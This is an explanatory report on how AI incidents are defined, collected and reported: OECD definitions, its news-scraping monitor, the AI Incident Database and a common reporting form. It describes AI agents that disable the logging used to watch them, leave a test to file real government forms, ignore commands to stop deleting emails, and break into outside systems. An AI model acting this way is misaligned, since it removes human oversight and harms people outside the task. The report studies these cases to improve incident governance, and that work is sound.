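# Who monitors AI incidents: the OECD, the G7 and national safety institutes

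## What counts as an AI incident, and who can be told of one

AI incident monitoring means finding out about events in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close to causing it, and recording them so that others can learn from them. Aviation and nuclear energy have long had arrangements of this kind. The practice is still new for AI, and no single office receives reports of every failure.

The developer is usually best placed to know of an incident because it holds the logs of what the model did, but even developers can be slow to notice. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a model from the AI company Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. Outsiders tend to learn later still. According to *Improving Frontier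 AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, the public heard of that year's failures only from independent researchers, government testers, companies that AI agents had broken into, and the developers themselves. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then, and GovAI infers that these laws have important gaps.

Whether an event must be reported depends first on whether it counts as an incident. Governments can start from an international definition, but it fits some failures much better than others.

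### The OECD's definitions

The definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, May 2024) sets it out, drawing on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. The paper first distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that could happen.

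The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident but has not yet caused the harm, so near misses count as hazards. Both definitions cover the same four kinds of harm, and a serious AI incident must meet a higher threshold for each kind.

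| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident (OECD) |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Injury or harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Serious violations or serious breaches |
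| Property, communities, environment | Harm | Serious harm |

These headings cover more than their names suggest. Health includes psychological harm. Damage to a person's reputation belongs under rights, while damage to a company's reputation or finances belongs under property. Election interference counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in some countries and as harm to communities in others. Harm can also occur before anyone releases the system, since training a model on proprietary material may infringe copyright.

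The category above a serious AI incident is an AI disaster, a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or a whole society and may strain or exceed its ability to cope on its own. For potential harm, the one category above an AI hazard is a serious AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster.

Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide how severe an incident must be to count as "serious", adding only that several small incidents may accumulate into a serious one. They aligned the wording with the EU AI Act, which was then close to adoption and whose Article 3(49) now sets a legal threshold for a "serious incident". The OECD's definition has no legal force, so an event can be a serious AI incident in the OECD's sense without anyone being obliged to report it.

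### Three invented cases

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to write up consultations. The tool leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and a doctor relying on the notes prescribes penicillin, which makes the patient ill. This is an AI incident because the omission harmed the patient's health, though indirectly, through the doctor's decision. If the patient had died, it would be a serious AI incident.

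If an AI system at an electricity company issues a command that would cut power to a town, and the engineer on duty cancels it in time, the event is an AI hazard rather than an incident. Nobody loses power, but the command could plausibly have disrupted critical infrastructure.

In the last case, staff at an AI company use an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) as an agent, which means it carries out a long task in many steps with little supervision. They instruct it to make a set of software tests run faster. The agent switches off the logging that the staff use to watch it, because the logging slows the tests down. A week later an engineer notices and turns the logging back on. No customer is affected and nothing is lost.

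This is not an AI incident by the OECD's definition, because nobody's health, rights or property suffered. The definition covers development as well as use, so the setting doesn't rule it out. It might be an AI hazard, which Perset and Aranda allow for at any stage of a system's life, but that label depends on a forecast, and the definition offers no way to settle disagreements about it. An engineer who thinks the agent merely took a clumsy shortcut will doubt that it could plausibly lead to an injury or a blackout, while a colleague who expects the same model to behave the same way on a hospital's servers will think it could.

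The staff would most want other developers to know that a model removed a human control without anyone telling it to, and neither label conveys this. If the agent had also deleted files that were expensive to replace, the event would arguably have been an AI incident, because financial loss to an organisation counts as harm to property. The reason for concern about the model would have been the same.

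The OECD's definition is still defensible, because it has to cover every sort of AI system, from recruitment software to self-driving cars, and for most of them the effect on people is what matters. Frontier models are different because their behaviour can be worth reporting well before it hurts anyone.

### A definition built on conduct

US agencies moved in this direction during 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented in May at a workshop of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, set out two working categories. One covered attacks on AI systems. The other, the "AI-induced incident", covered misuse and malfunction but still required that harm had occurred.

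By October NIST had published something different together with two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The definition in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) concerns what they call a control incident. It has three elements:

- an AI agent takes significant actions;
- neither its operator nor an attacker directed it to take them;
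- the actions compromise the rules, controls or security measures that the operator put in place to limit the task or to ensure human oversight.

Such an event "may or may not affect an external party". If an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident.

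The agent that switched off its logging easily fits this definition if the action counts as significant. A real episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 seems to fit it too. According to Hoefer, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. It is hard to name a harm under the OECD's definition beyond some wasted official time, but the model had plainly moved from a test into a live government process.

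The agencies wrote the definition for voluntary guidance, aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It is also hard for outsiders to apply, because recognising a control incident requires knowing what the operator told the agent to do and what limits were in force, and often only the operator knows that. A journalist can see that a patient fell ill but can hardly see that an agent inside a company went beyond its instructions. A test based on the agent's conduct catches more of the failures that matter for frontier models, but it leaves outsiders more dependent on the developer's account.

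### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "incident reporting" for any flow of information about AI failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for the same NIST workshop in May, distinguishes three activities that are often grouped under that term. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

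Information sharing is the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It needs no triggering event, flows in many directions, and is meant for collective learning. The Frontier Model Forum runs such a scheme under a voluntary agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025. In a longer brief on the subject, the Forum says the scheme covers weaknesses in models, outside threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An agent that oversteps its task does not fit neatly into any of these categories, although the Forum lists "model autonomy" among the worrying capabilities.

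The Forum uses "incident reporting" to mean formally notifying a designated public authority that a qualifying event has occurred. The notice is given within a set period and goes one way, typically from the company to the authority. The obligation usually comes from law, though a company may also report voluntarily. Much communication with governments doesn't qualify as incident reporting in this sense. When one of OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). In another case, a European Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Euractiv that the EU's AI regulator knew about a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI about it. The company had not submitted a formal incident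 report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

Incident response means containing the problem, repairing the damage and recovering from it. It happens in real time, and the developer's own technical, legal and security teams usually lead it. In the logging case, it would mean stopping the agent, restoring the logs and finding out what the agent did during the week when nobody could watch it. A company can do all this well without telling anyone. The Forum also points out that an authority that can receive reports may not have the capacity to act on them.

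The Forum argues from its distinctions that companies will share less information if doing so exposes them to reporting duties, and that voluntary channels generally suit near misses and other lesser events better than mandatory ones. Its members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow duties. GovAI, by contrast, wants the reporting of near misses to be compulsory. Concern about candour extends beyond the industry, however. Hoefer, who welcomes the growth of incident reporting, observes that a frank account of what failed and when the company knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to a safety engineer.

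Once somebody has received information about an event, three tasks remain. Collecting means gathering accounts of separate events in one place. Classifying means deciding, under some definition, which events are incidents or hazards, what kind of harm they involved and how severe it was. Analysing means working out why an event happened and whether the same failure recurs.

The OECD applies its definitions to news coverage in its public monitor, which is enough to collect a great many events and sort them roughly. But finding the cause of a frontier model's behaviour requires logs, instructions and test conditions, which news articles seldom contain. The body with the widest collection of incidents may therefore be poorly placed to explain the failures it records.

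### Who can be told, and who can insist

Four kinds of body recur in any account of AI incidents, and only one of them can compel a developer to report.

The OECD collects press reports of AI incidents and hazards and has written a common form for describing them. It relies on the press because many incidents are never disclosed publicly, as its *AI Incidents* overview explains, and because it cannot make companies disclose them.

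The G7 is a forum of seven large advanced economies, in which the EU also takes part. In its Hiroshima Code of October 2023, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to share information about incidents, but the code is voluntary and the G7 has no regulator to enforce it.

Safety institutes are government bodies that test and study advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They rely on developers to cooperate and cannot force them to report incidents. CAISI examines models before and after release under agreements that its parent agency, NIST, says drive "voluntary product improvements". The October guidance calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for AI, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Federal agencies recommend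 cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

Under the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Office has held enforcement powers since August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews story reporting that, by mid-October, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

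In the United States, the power to compel companies to report incidents lies mainly with individual states, including California. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a disclosure process. But at the end of November, Fischer and Presta could still find no federal law that clearly required companies to report when their models break out of a test.

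## The OECD monitor that finds incidents in the news

Where no law requires a company to report a failure, outsiders usually learn of it from journalists, if at all. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically searches the news every day and adds an entry to a public database whenever a language model classifies a story as describing an incident or hazard under the OECD's definitions. On 2 December 2026, AIM held about 19,565 entries. The OECD still labels it a beta version and calls it an "automated media discourse monitor".

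The OECD monitor records what news outlets publish about AI and harm. How closely its records match the harm that AI actually does depends partly on the software that sorts the stories and partly on what the press covers.

### From a news story to an entry

The OECD has used its current method since November 2024. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news comes from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Event Registry groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event" and tags each event with the concepts that appear in it. The OECD retrieves about 1,000 events a day that have AI-related tags, such as "generative AI", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".

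Two OpenAI models then sort these events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, first removes events that seem unrelated to either category. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest again. At this stage the models receive only Event Registry's summary of each event.

Next, the models classify each article from its content instead of the summary. If the articles' labels differ from the event's existing label, the event takes the most common label among the articles. In the OECD's example, the models first classify an event as an incident from its summary. They then classify two of its three articles as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. If none of the articles counts as an incident or a hazard, the event is dropped as unrelated.

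This second reading guards against misleading summaries, but it counts every article equally. Suppose a local paper reports that a patient fell ill after the invented hospital's AI tool left a penicillin allergy out of the patient's notes, while two national papers write about the software flaw and never mention the patient. Two of the three articles would then describe a hazard, so the monitor would record a real injury as a potential one.

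A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary of each entry and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity, the country and the groups affected. It works from the top three articles, each from a different outlet, ranked by the outlet's standing within its own country. The OECD chose this rule to balance the popularity of outlets against fair geographical representation. The model writes its description when the entry goes into the database, so the description cannot include what reporters find out later.

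In the last step, the software looks for duplicates. It converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the new summary with those already in the database using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software selects the ten closest summaries, and o3-mini checks whether any of them belongs with the new one. If none does, the monitor creates a new entry.

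Some duplicates still get through, and each entry adds one to the total. For 12 September 2026, the OECD has one entry about the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI calling for slower AI development, and another about the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreeing to slow down. Two entries for 12 November are about candidates who may have used AI-equipped glasses to cheat in South Korean exams, and both cover the same tax accountants' exam.

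Slow-developing stories cause a related problem. The monitor processes events that are one to four days old and keeps adding new articles to an event for four days. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of coverage, and it concedes that the software will probably mistake later articles for a separate event. One incident from 14 September 2026 is Iowa's plan for spending $126 million from a settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers on its social media platforms. The harm came before the settlement, and only the spending plan was new.

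### OpenAI's models as judges

Every model that the OECD names in describing its method comes from OpenAI, so OpenAI's models classify whether news stories about OpenAI describe incidents. The results don't always favour OpenAI. The monitor's newest entry on 2 December 2026, which it labelled an incident, concerned Icecat, a Dutch data company that is suing OpenAI for allegedly copying its product database to train ChatGPT.

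But a single entry proves little. If the models were biased towards OpenAI, most of the evidence would be in the stories they rejected, and the public database contains only the stories they kept. The OECD could test for this bias by running the same stories through another company's model or by swapping the company names, but it doesn't mention any such test in its account of the method.

That account also seems out of date. Each entry on the live site includes a short, model-written explanation of its label. Several of these explanations rule out the labels "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use", which do not appear in the published method. The OECD has evidently changed its instructions to the models since it published the method, and it may have changed the models too.

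The OECD gives no error rates for its current system, but its *Event Registry data* gives some for the software it used before November 2024. That software was built around RoBERTa, an earlier kind of language model. It took a sentence that named two things, such as Tesla and its Autopilot system, and estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving both. On the test set, 89% of the examples it flagged were incidents (its precision), and it found 90% of the incidents (its recall).

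The test set behind those figures contained 245 incidents and 94 examples of other things, whereas in the daily news perhaps one AI event in a hundred is an incident or a hazard. When real cases are that rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false entries than true ones. But the OECD had picked the 94 to resemble incidents, which made them harder to tell apart than ordinary news. Precision on real news could therefore have been higher or lower than 89%. The software was much worse at identifying the kind of harm, with a precision of 57%. GPT-4o interprets text far better than RoBERTa, but nobody outside the OECD can say how many of the monitor's entries are wrong.

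### How many entries, and of what kind

The OECD gives two figures for the monitor's daily yield on the same page. It first says that about 1,000 events a day produce around 10 incidents or hazards, then a few lines later gives an average of 30. Both are probably right, but for different periods. During 2025 the monitor gained about 330 entries a month, or 11 a day, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Between 12 November and 2 December 2026, the OECD's displayed total rose from about 19,011 to about 19,565, or 28 a day. The OECD may have updated one figure and overlooked the other.

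Growth rates like this are rough because the OECD also revises old entries. It is reclassifying everything from before November 2024 with the new method, which may be why the total fell from about 17,629 on 14 September 2026 to about 17,048 in the OECD's count two days later. The monitor grew by about 25 entries a day up to 2 December if measured from the higher total, or about 33 if measured from the lower one.

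On any of these figures, the monitor is growing at more than twice its 2025 pace. Journalists write far more about AI than they did, so this growth does not show that AI is doing more than twice as much harm. The OECD notes on the site that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. An increase in stories about new products would lower that share even if the number of injuries stayed the same, so the fall is not evidence of greater safety either.

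The entries themselves give another reason for caution. Of the twenty newest on 2 December, ten were incidents and ten were hazards. Eight of the hazards were warnings or forecasts:

- Elon Musk warned that AI could lead to human extinction.
- The Greek prime minister warned students about deepfakes.
- A former OpenAI researcher predicted a collapse in asset prices.
- Financial authorities in Switzerland and Denmark warned of AI-driven cyberattacks.
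- A British minister advised people to keep two bank accounts.
- The credit rating agency Fitch published a stress test.
- The US National Security Agency urged organisations to modernise their encryption, after AI had found weaknesses in current methods.

The ninth was a story about Chinese companies using desktop graphics chips to get around American export controls. Only the tenth, about an automated attack on two Greek ministries that their security teams stopped, resembles a near miss in the engineering sense.

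The National Security Agency's warning was based on weaknesses that somebody had found. Musk's remarks about extinction in a podcast interview are hard to fit under the OECD's definition of a hazard, because nothing happened beyond the interview itself, yet the monitor files them under "Physical (death)". Other entries from the autumn record a German start-up raising $30 million for military drone software and an Israeli company unveiling a missile. The two companies' promise to slow down is also listed as a hazard. The number of hazards is therefore a poor measure of how often AI systems nearly cause harm, because it largely counts people talking about AI.

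The monitor also treats allegations unevenly. When parents from eight US states sued Google, claiming that its Gemini tools damage children's education, the monitor recorded an incident because the lawsuit made a concrete claim of harm, even though no court had confirmed the allegations. It recorded the case of the South Korean exam candidates as a hazard because officials were still investigating and nobody had confirmed the allegations.

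The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, groups the monitor's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time and finds that some themes take up a growing share, some attract attention intermittently, and some are in decline.

Working with shares is a sensible way to handle the growth of AI news, because it removes the part of each increase that all themes have in common. But it can mislead, because a theme's share can fall while its number of stories rises. If privacy accounted for 20 stories out of 100 in one year and 30 out of 300 in the next, its share would fall from 20% to 10% even though the number of privacy stories had gone up by half. The OECD allows for this by describing the declining themes as receiving "comparatively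 less coverage". A government could reasonably use the paper to see where public attention is moving, but it would need other evidence before cutting its spending on a declining theme.

### What the press leaves out

The monitor cannot find an event that no outlet has reported. This matters a good deal for frontier models, because journalists may never hear about an agent that switches off its own logging inside an AI company. Even the company may be slow to notice a failure, as Anthropic was with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

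The ranking of outlets narrows the record further. A specialist security site might explain how an agent got past a control, but if three better-known outlets have covered the same event, o3-mini will write the entry from their articles. Mistakes in those articles pass into the database because the OECD does not independently verify them. It warns users to expect errors and omissions, and asks them not to present the monitor's contents as the official views of the OECD or its members.

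Coverage also differs from place to place. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured how much attention news outlets in six countries gave to different AI risks. They used 40 keywords to search a global news index for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. After removing press-release sites and news aggregators, they had about 178,000 links, but because of missing pages and paywalls they could get the text of only 31,252 articles.

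GPT-4o, which the OECD also uses, picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the negative effects, producing 36,793 summaries from 12,385 articles. The model then assigned each summary to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications of AI risk. On a sample of 300 summaries that the researchers had classified by hand, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false positives. For each of four categories, the table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned it. An article could mention more than one category.

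| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

The differences between countries were larger than chance would easily explain in all seven categories except privacy and security. Failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to a frontier model misbehaving, were not a leading subject in any country. They appeared in 21.4% of Israeli articles and 20.0% of American ones, and less often in the other four countries.

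Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones, but the two groups were often writing about different things. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Socioeconomic and environmental harm came up in 25.7% of articles from right-leaning outlets, a much lower share than in any other group, though these outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

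The study can't show whether the press distorts the picture, because it had no independent count of harms to compare with the coverage. South African outlets may write more about inequality because AI affects inequality more in South Africa. The study also left out paywalled newspapers and everything in languages other than English. Still, its findings show that it is risky to compare countries by the number of entries in a news database. If the monitor held fewer discrimination cases from India than from Israel, the cause could be the systems in use there or the interests of editors, and the entries alone would not show which. The OECD ranks outlets within each country, which changes which articles describe an event but not which events the country's press covers.

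When the OECD launched the monitor, it called incidents in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". It now says that they probably represent a subset of all incidents and hazards and provide a useful starting point. It plans to add court rulings and the decisions of supervisory authorities, and it is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

This is a good answer to the complaint that events are missing, but a weaker one to the complaint that the sample is skewed, because collecting more of the same news would not correct the skew. It also doesn't deal with the speeches, forecasts and funding rounds among the hazards. Court rulings would help with the missing events and the skew, but keeping out items that aren't events needs a stricter rule about what counts as one.

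### A database with editors

The AI Incident Database is older than the OECD's monitor and separate from it, and people decide what goes in. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that its founders took the idea partly from CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anyone can submit a published report about an incident. Most submissions are news articles, but they can also be court filings or prosecutors' press releases.

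An editor then checks the submission against the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). The report must describe a specific event that harmed, or nearly harmed, somebody or something. The harm must also be one that probably would not have happened in much the same way without AI. If the database already has the event, the editor attaches the report to the existing record. A later lawsuit or a regulator's response doesn't create a new incident, so Iowa's spending plan would not have counted as one.

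The guide is also strict about near harm. The system must have helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system must have stopped those events. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked as intended. The editors class general risks and warnings as "issues" and give them no incident number, which would exclude Musk's interview and most of the other hazards from 2 December.

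The database is much smaller because careful editing takes time. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. Earlier roundups listed 108 for the three months to January and 109 for February to April. That makes 365 in nine months, while the OECD monitor added about 550 entries in under three weeks of November and December. The comparison overstates the monitor's lead, since many of its entries are hazards that the database's editors would have rejected.

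Editors can also add older incidents, which the monitor's four-day window makes difficult. In the summer of 2026 they added several, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021 and the failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in 2023. Some additions concerned agents acting against people's wishes. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta and ignored her commands to stop. In another, an agent inside Meta allegedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees. Such events can reach a public database only after somebody has made them public.

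The editors' interests shape the collection. At least 15 of the 148 summer incidents come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press for other incidents the international media had missed. The search preserved cases that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, but it also made AI harm look unusually common in Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

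The database's editors record public allegations without ruling on every claim, and they add words like "reportedly" and "allegedly" to incident titles when the facts are in doubt. Readers can at least see that a claim is unproven, and can open the source reports stored with each incident.

The database also uses a language model, but at a later stage than the OECD does. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. The first time, the model summarises the reports, identifies the harms and classifies the risk under the same MIT scheme that Allaham and colleagues used. The second time, it rates the severity of harm in each of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and invasion of privacy. For this rating the model receives only a structured list of harms, because the commentary in news reports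 had been misleading it.

In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents, and occasionally by much more. Mylius therefore asks readers to treat trends in the results as illustrative. As in the OECD's system, a developer's model assesses stories about that developer, but a mistake here does less damage. The editors have already accepted the incident, and the tool stores a short justification for each decision, so a person can find and correct errors. In the OECD's system, the public can't see when GPT-4o mini has wrongly discarded an event.

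The tool's results suggest that some harms are rising while others are falling. In January, Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that incidents involving malicious use of AI had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. The researchers had not yet fully validated the classifier. Atherton told Booth that closer media scrutiny explains part of the overall rise, and that journalists cover only some incidents and only some of those reach the database.

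Booth also found that the developer of the AI system was unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023. Scams are one reason. When a fake video circulates on Facebook, reporters can name Meta as the platform's owner, but they often cannot find out which company's model made the video. When the developer is unknown, a regulator or rival developer cannot use the incident record to trace the failure to a particular model.

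## The OECD's common form for reporting an incident

In February 2025 the OECD published 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, so that people such as victims, hospital staff and developers could report what they know in the same terms in any country. They may know details that never reach a newspaper, such as which model was running and what its instructions were. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the criteria as a basis for voluntary and compulsory national reporting schemes.

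A common format would mainly help analysts compare incidents across countries. If an AI diagnostic tool misread the same kind of scan in Canada and in Japan, an analyst reading both reports could spot the connection. Governments would keep their own laws and decide how to respond. Perset and colleagues wanted governments to agree on a format before setting up their reporting schemes, because reconciling incompatible schemes afterwards would be expensive.

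### How 88 criteria became 29

Perset and colleagues began with four existing schemes. The OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database supplied criteria for describing incidents. A 2022 OECD framework for classifying AI systems supplied technical criteria, such as how far a system can act without a person. The fourth was the OECD's Global Portal on Product Recalls, which gathers notices about unsafe products from 47 jurisdictions.

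Together the four schemes yielded 88 possible criteria. The OECD kept the ten that appeared in at least three of them, including the country, the sector and the people affected. It then added 19 to cover important details the ten missed, such as who is submitting the report and how large the losses were. This method favours what existing schemes record, and none of the four is meant for a developer reporting on its own unreleased model.

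Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the names of the system and its developer are optional, so somebody could submit a complete report that doesn't identify the system. That is reasonable for a victim who can't find out which system was involved, but a developer could leave the same fields blank. Countries that adopt the form may make more of the criteria mandatory.

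### The form applied to the "Brad Pitt" fraud

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the framework with the case of a woman who was convinced by deepfake videos and AI-generated images that she was in touch with the actor Brad Pitt. She received requests for money, small at first and then larger, and paid 830,000 euros in total.

The table shows the OECD's form filled in for this case with details from the article. The OECD did not fill it in itself. An asterisk marks each mandatory field, and the fields are grouped by the OECD's eight "dimensions".

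| Group | Criterion | Entry for the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 1. Title* | Woman loses €830,000 to a fake Brad Pitt |
| | 2. Description* | A fraudster used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to pose as the actor and asked for growing sums |
| | 3. AI system's link to the incident* | Overreliance and intentional misuse (here, misuse) |
| | 4. Submitter* | Name, role and email of someone with partial knowledge of the case |
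| | 5. Date of first known occurrence | Blank (the article gives only "last year") |
| | 6. Country | Blank (not stated) |
| | 7. Supporting material* | Link to the article; ideally also the videos and messages |
| | 8. Name and version of the system | Unknown |
| | 9. Developer or deployer | Developer unknown; the fraudster used the tools |
| Harm details | 10. Severity* | Incident, or serious incident if the country sets its threshold below this loss |
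| | 11. Harm type* | Economic; psychological |
| | 12. Quantification of harm | €830,000; one person |
| | 13. Unintended or wrongful use | Yes, fraud |
| People and planet | 14. Affected stakeholders | Consumer |
| | 15. Impact on human rights | Left unticked |
| | 16. Related OECD AI principles | Transparency; safety |
| Economic context | 17. Industry | No obvious fit |
| | 18. Business function | Other (the target was a private person) |
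| | 19. Critical infrastructure | Left unticked |
| | 20. Breadth of deployment | Unknown |
| Data and input | 21. Link to training data | Unknown |
| AI model | 22. Link to the model | Unknown |
| | 23. Usage rights | Unknown |
| | 24. Interaction of several AI systems | Unknown |
| Task and output | 25. Task | Content generation |
| | 26. Maximum autonomy | None, if a person directed the tools throughout |
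| Other information | 27. Actions taken | Remediation: the authorities are trying to recover the money |
| | 28. Steps to reproduce | Blank |
| | 29. Additional information | The requests began small |

The mandatory fields are easy to complete, and they describe what happened to the victim. The technical fields are mostly empty because she could not know which programs made the videos. An investigator reading this report would learn that someone misused a content generator, but not which company's safeguards failed to stop it.

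One of the answer lists also treats "Overreliance and intentional misuse" as a single option, so the fraudster falls into the same category as the doctor in the invented hospital case, who trusted an AI tool's notes. The submitter can add a few words to make the difference clear, and there is a separate box for wrongful use. But a count of the ticks for this option would not distinguish deliberate misuse from misplaced trust.

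### A failure inside an AI company

The form is harder to complete for the invented agent that switched off its own logging for a week. The staff know almost everything about the system, but some of the mandatory fields don't fit the event. They must choose a type of harm although nobody was harmed, so they can only select "other" or guess what harm might have followed. For severity, they could choose "hazard" if they agree that the event could plausibly have led to harm.

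Submitters also have to state how the AI system was linked to the event. "Direct cause" covers malfunctions and erroneous outputs, while "human error" covers operators who configured a system wrongly or monitored it poorly. After an incident involving an AI agent, an engineer who thinks the agent had too many permissions could honestly tick "human error", and a colleague who thinks it overrode an obvious limit could tick "direct cause". A company worried about its reputation would probably prefer "human error". No option describes a system that went beyond its instructions, although submitters can write this under "other".

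The optional fields cause further trouble:

- **Model version.** Developers may train many versions of a model before releasing one. The agent's version may have only an internal label, which would mean nothing to an outsider.
- **Internal or public deployment.** The options for breadth of deployment run from a pilot project to use across many countries. The staff could tick "pilot project", but so could a hospital ward trying out a product that is already on sale.
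- **Compute.** The form has no field for the computing power used to train the model, though EU and Californian law both use it to help decide which models they cover.
- **Dates.** The form records only when the incident first occurred. It has no field for when the staff noticed, so the week without logs disappears.
- **Autonomy.** The staff had meant to keep watch over the agent, which the OECD calls "human-on-the-loop". By switching off the logs, the agent moved itself towards "human-out-of-the-loop". The form allows only one answer.

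The form's most serious omission is the chain of events: what instructions the agent had, which tools it could use, what it did at each step and where it went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough for spotting trends. It contrasts this with a draft of the EU's code of practice, under which companies would report the chain of events as far as they could reconstruct it, along with a root cause analysis. Anyone using the OECD's form has to put all of that in the free-text description or an attachment.

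*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a register with mandatory fields for how an agent failed, where anything the evidence doesn't support is marked as missing. It notes that the OECD monitor has no such required fields. The 29 criteria don't add them, so two developers could describe the same kind of failure in such different words that nobody would connect the reports.

Staff may also have answers that they are unwilling to give because the information is confidential. The form requires supporting material, which in this case would be internal logs. It also has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident, which could show others how to get around a safeguard. Perset and colleagues say that sharing should respect privacy, intellectual property and security laws, but the form has no way to mark an answer as confidential.

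*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD's form with a European Commission template and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. The OECD's form is stronger in some respects. It puts more emphasis on how a system is used, how autonomous it is and whether several systems interacted, and it covers a wider range of affected people than the Commission's template.

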